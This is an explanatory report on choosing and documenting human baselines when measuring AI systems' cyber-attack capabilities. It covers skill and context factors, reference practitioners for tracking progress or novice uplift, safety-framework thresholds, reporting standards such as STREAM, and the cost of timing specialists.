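The separate comparisons are a poor basis for a conversion table. Beginners at the Austrian hacking competition reported taking about 5 times as long as experts, METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the best teams with AI were about 4 times as fast as similar teams without it. Multiplying these figures gives a factor of 360, which would turn a ten-hour task for an unaided beginner into less than two minutes for an expert insider with AI.

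The advantages of skill and AI assistance don't always multiply. In a reverse-engineering experiment by Basque and colleagues that varied both, unaided experts and novices with AI each worked about twice as fast as unaided novices. Multiplying the two advantages predicts that experts with AI would work four times as fast as unaided novices, but they worked only about twice as fast.

The two advantages overlap because they save the same work: the AI's summaries gave novices information that experts could already work out for themselves.

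The same thing happens with context. The table below breaks down the invented times for the document-sharing application, where an experienced tester needed ten hours.

| Stage | Starting case | Specialist in this type of flaw | Insider | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how the application works | 4 hours | 2 hours | None | 1 hour |
| Finding the flaw | 5 hours | 1.25 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
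| Exploiting it and checking the result | 1 hour | 0.75 hours | 1 hour | 0.5 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 4 hours | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |

If the savings are multiplied, a specialist who helped write the application and uses AI would take 10 hours × 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.3, or about 11 minutes. Taking the fastest time at each stage gives an hour. The real figure could be somewhat lower than an hour, because more than one advantage might save time within the same stage. But someone who already knows the application can't save any more time on learning it.

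The factors also come from very different tasks, such as a five-minute software job for the context gap and a single hacking puzzle for the skill gap. Multiplying the largest figure from each study combines the extremes of several small samples, and the result may not match any real practitioner.

Changing the test conditions can also change the AI system's results. If an evaluator gives both the tester and the AI system the source code, the human time falls, but the system will probably also solve more tasks. Dividing the old horizon by the human speed-up would then underestimate the new one, because the formula for k assumes that the AI system's results stay the same. The evaluator has to run the AI system again under the new conditions and fit a new horizon.

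## Which reference practitioner suits which purpose, and what should a study report?

No table can convert one practitioner's time into another's, so an evaluator has to choose the practitioner before anyone starts work. The right choice depends on how readers will use the result.

| Use of the baseline | Reference practitioner | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking AI progress over years | A practising specialist, new to the target and working without AI | The task length at which AI systems succeed |
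| Judging how much AI helps a low-skilled attacker | A novice or a technical person from another field | Success with the AI system and without it |
| Judging whether AI exceeds the best attackers | A top specialist or team | Which tasks each can complete at all |
| Estimating labour saved | A professional who does this job, with their usual knowledge and tools | Paid hours before and after |

### Tracking progress

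For tracking progress, keeping the practitioners' skill level constant matters more than the exact level, because uniformly faster practitioners leave the doubling time unchanged. A practising specialist is the convenient choice because an evaluator can hire similar people again next year. The ban on AI tools also has to remain in place, since a practitioner who uses the latest assistant gets faster with every release.

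Practitioners who meet the same definition of "skilled" in different years may not be equally skilled. A tester with five years' experience in 2028 may have spent most of those years working with AI, and could be slower without it than a tester with the same experience was in 2023. Evaluators can check for this by asking each new group of baseliners to repeat a few old tasks. Suppose the original group took two hours on these tasks and the new group takes three. The new group is 1.5 times slower, so a new task that takes it 12 hours would have taken the original group about eight. Without this correction, evaluators would overestimate by 50% the time horizon of a system whose limit is tasks like this one. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, that error is equivalent to almost three months of progress.

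Practitioners who work without AI are becoming rare. This matters to an employer, but researchers can still use them as a fixed reference for a trend line, just as engineers still rate engines in horsepower even though few people now work with horses.

Ranking AI systems tested at the same time doesn't require a human baseline, because readers can compare the systems' results without knowing how long the tasks take a person. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

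### Helping a low-skilled attacker

An expert's completion time is nearly useless for judging what AI does for beginners. The worry is that AI lets people attack a hospital who couldn't before. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main risk is a sharp drop in the difficulty of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or impossible for less sophisticated attackers. They count the time, effort and knowledge a human attacker needs, and the difficulty of repeating the attack on many targets.

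The test therefore needs two groups of novices, or technical people without security training, one with the AI system and one without. RAND's trial used this design. Success rates are a better main result than hours taken, because most unaided novices never finish the harder tasks.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the comparison group works with no AI or with a model that anyone can already download. Suppose 2% of novices complete an attack with no AI, 20% with the downloadable model, and 60% with the new system. The new system adds 58 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 40 compared with what criminals already have. The 58-point figure measures how much AI has changed the danger overall, while a company deciding whether to release the new system needs the 40-point figure.

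Testing only novices could miss the larger danger if AI helps skilled attackers more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this worry. It models nine attack scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the best-resourced state institutions, and estimates how much AI raises the expected damage compared with little or no AI use. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, but neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. These estimates rest on judgements by experts and by language models standing in for experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

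Adding a second group of moderately skilled attackers is more sensible than replacing the novices with experts, which would leave the original question unanswered.

### Exceeding the best attackers

To claim that AI exceeds the best human attackers, an evaluator needs top specialists, and probably a team of them, since a long attack draws on several specialities. Whether the specialists can complete an attack matters more than how fast they do it. If they complete everything the AI system does, only more slowly, AI has made such attacks cheaper but has not made new ones possible.

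Many of the best attackers work for intelligence agencies and won't respond to a study's recruitment notice. Even if all of them were willing, a small study would probably miss the very best. If an evaluator hired five people at random from a speciality's 300 leading practitioners, the chance of including any of the top ten would be only about 16%.

If an AI system loses to the hired specialists, it doesn't exceed the best attackers on those tasks, so the comparison is still useful. But if it wins, the evaluator can claim only that it beat those particular specialists.

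Time limits are the other weakness. A specialist who fails in 40 hours might succeed in four months, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding a previously unknown flaw can take months of expert research. Few evaluators can pay for a trial that long. A partial substitute is to test the AI system on software that skilled people have already searched for years. If it finds a serious flaw that they all missed, this is better evidence of superhuman ability than beating five people in a week, though nobody can say exactly how hard the earlier searchers looked.

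### Estimating labour saved

An employer wants to know how many hours of its own staff's time an AI system would save. If the system succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt saves nothing, then

expected saving = p × T − c

T is the time the task takes staff now, and c is the time they spend instructing the system and checking its work. The table uses the invented times for the document-sharing application, with a success rate of 50% and c set to half an hour.

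| Who does the task now | T | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tester without AI | 10 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Outside tester with an AI assistant | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| In-house tester who helped to write the application | 1.5 hours | 15 minutes |

The same AI system saves 18 times as much in the first row as in the last.

For this purpose, the practitioner should be whoever does the job in practice, with their usual knowledge and tools, including AI.

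Such a figure applies to one kind of workplace and goes out of date when the staff get a better AI assistant. But the labour saved does differ between workplaces and change over time, which a single stable number would hide. The evaluator can report results for two or three common jobs, with the date and the names of the AI tools.

### How safety frameworks describe the human

AI companies publish safety frameworks that state which capabilities would make them add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks. A threshold such as "significantly helps attackers" means little until someone specifies which attackers and what the help is compared with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members all name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting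 and evaluating these thresholds can be difficult.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold in the main table of the version that took effect in July, which was still current on Anthropic's website in early December. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, among other subjects, and Anthropic says it includes tiers for evaluating models.

The table's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how a company can define a human comparator. The lower one concerns help to people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". The higher one concerns whether a model could replace "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to the footnotes, a small number means, for example, hundreds, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The model's users are a well-resourced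 team, which might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

This specifies the skill level and, unusually, which AI tools the human used for comparison can use. But the lower threshold doesn't quantify "significantly help", which could mean raising a graduate's chance of success from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 50%.

One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for models to replace all of the company's own research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This is the right kind of comparator for measuring labour saved, because it specifies both the workforce and the cost.

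Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold can't be deployed until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and one that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one form of cyber risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". That description could apply to an inexperienced teenager or to an experienced criminal who has never attacked a power company, and it doesn't specify how much lower the barriers must get.

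In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. It based this on internal evaluations and "expert assessments", a phrase that could mean anything from a timed comparison to an informal discussion. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. The revision is a good opportunity to define the human practitioner used as the reference.

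Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, as qualitative accounts of how an AI system could "uplift" people or carry out harmful actions itself. Uplift depends on a person's starting skill, which differs greatly between a novice and a professional. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind write of lower barriers for "malicious actors of all attack levels". That is a reasonable description of the danger, but a baseline that mixes people of all levels won't give an evaluator a meaningful average.

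### The American tests are classified

A June 2026 executive order gave the US Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI's cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a system becomes a "covered frontier model", as McDermott explains in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the accompanying voluntary testing framework on time.

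The order gives no public definition of a covered frontier model, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold involves a human comparator, or which one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, and recommends independent assessors from federally funded research centres.

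The agencies could publish a description of their reference practitioner, such as "a practising penetration tester working without AI for up to 40 hours", without revealing any of the test tasks. They have good reasons to keep the tasks secret, since a developer could train a model on them.

Public evaluations could be clearer too. NIST writes that the range "The Last Ones" would take "a human expert roughly 20 hours", while AISI put it at 14. The gap could come from a different expert, a revised estimate or a different rule about breaks, and the word "expert" is too vague to show which. In draft guidance, CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, does at least ask evaluators to quantify uncertainty and not to apply benchmark results beyond their intended scope, according to ExecutiveGov.

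### What studies leave out

Poor reporting of human baselines is common across AI research. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to compare people and AI reliably. They propose a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline.

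*HumanVQA* (2026), a newer audit of AI vision tests, examined 101 benchmark reports, of which 49 had a human baseline. Forty-seven of those gave a score, but only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. A missing time limit would make the human figure almost impossible to interpret in a security study, where the time taken is usually the result, though it may do little harm when the task is to describe a photograph.

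*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, contains requirements that security evaluators could adopt with few changes. A report should state:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
- how the people performed, and any differences between their test and the AI system's
- the testing conditions and the resources people could use
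- the reason for the choice of average, if it is neither the mean nor the measure used for the AI system

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps. It suggests that developers could fix many of these gaps by learning from their peers' best practices.

### A complete specification for one task

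The specification below is for the document-sharing application, where the tester has to find a flaw and read a file in the administrator's folder. Its purpose is to track progress. All the numbers are invented, but an evaluator could use the wording almost unchanged.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Skill | Three to eight years of paid penetration testing, and success on a separate two-hour web task |
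| Speciality | Web applications as the main area of work |
| Number and recruitment | Six people, from an open advertisement, none employed by the evaluator |
| Context | No previous contact with the application or its code |
| Brief | Source code, an ordinary user account and the goal, with no hint about the flaw; identical for the AI system |
| Tools | The AI system's standard security tools, plus personal scripts and web search; no published solutions |
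| AI use | None, including decompiler plugins and AI answers in search results |
| Clock | Active time from opening the brief to reading the file; includes learning, excludes breaks, unattended scans and report writing |
| Time limit | 30 active hours, spread over up to two weeks |
| Pay | A fixed hourly rate and a bonus for success, with none for speed |
| Failures | Running out of time counts as "more than 30 hours"; stopping early counts as "more than the time spent"; technical faults don't count |
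| Averaging | Geometric mean from a lognormal curve fitted to all valid attempts, with METR's figure for the spread |

The 30-hour limit is three times the ten hours the evaluator expects the task to take. With METR's spread, about 8% of attempts would take more than 30 hours, so failures should be rare enough for the curve to account for them.

Suppose five people succeed, after 6, 8, 9, 12 and 18 hours, and the sixth runs out of time. The fitted geometric mean is 12.7 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 24 hours. The report should give this figure, the six individual results, and the geometric mean of the successes alone (9.9 hours), which readers can compare with results from studies that leave out failures.

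To answer a different question, the evaluator would change the relevant rows and rerun the test. For instance, to estimate the labour saved for the company's own staff, they would recruit people who know the application, allow them their usual AI tools, and use the arithmetic mean.

### What good baselines cost

The six attempts in the example take 83 paid hours. If the evaluator has to screen eight people to find six who pass, screening adds another 16 hours. At $200 an hour, the rate in the Stanford notice, one task costs nearly $20,000 before bonuses. Even then, the estimate of how long the task takes a human is uncertain by almost a factor of two in each direction.

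Longer tasks quickly become unaffordable for a small organisation. Two successful 32-hour attempts at each of fifty tasks take 3,200 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for ten specialists. At $200 an hour, their pay would be $640,000. If half of all attempts fail after 32 hours, the evaluator needs 6,400 hours and $1.28 million, excluding the cost of building the tasks.

Whether two attempts per task are enough depends on the purpose. With METR's spread, two attempts per task estimate the average length of all fifty tasks to within about 17%, which is precise enough for tracking progress over a large set of tasks. They estimate the length of a single task only to within a factor of about three, which is far too imprecise for a claim about one particular attack. For that kind of claim, the evaluator would do better to pay for more attempts at fewer tasks.

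Paying a million dollars to time people on tasks looks unwise if AI systems solve those tasks within months. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The human times still have some value after that, because evaluators can reuse them to check later expert estimates or new groups of baseliners.

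Several evaluators could share the cost by agreeing on one specification and pooling their human completion times, while keeping the tasks private. An evaluator who can't afford even that can still follow the STREAM standard's rule for studies without a human baseline. Under that rule, the evaluator explains why a baseline wasn't feasible or appropriate, offers another reference point such as expert judgement, and describes how the experts reached that judgement.
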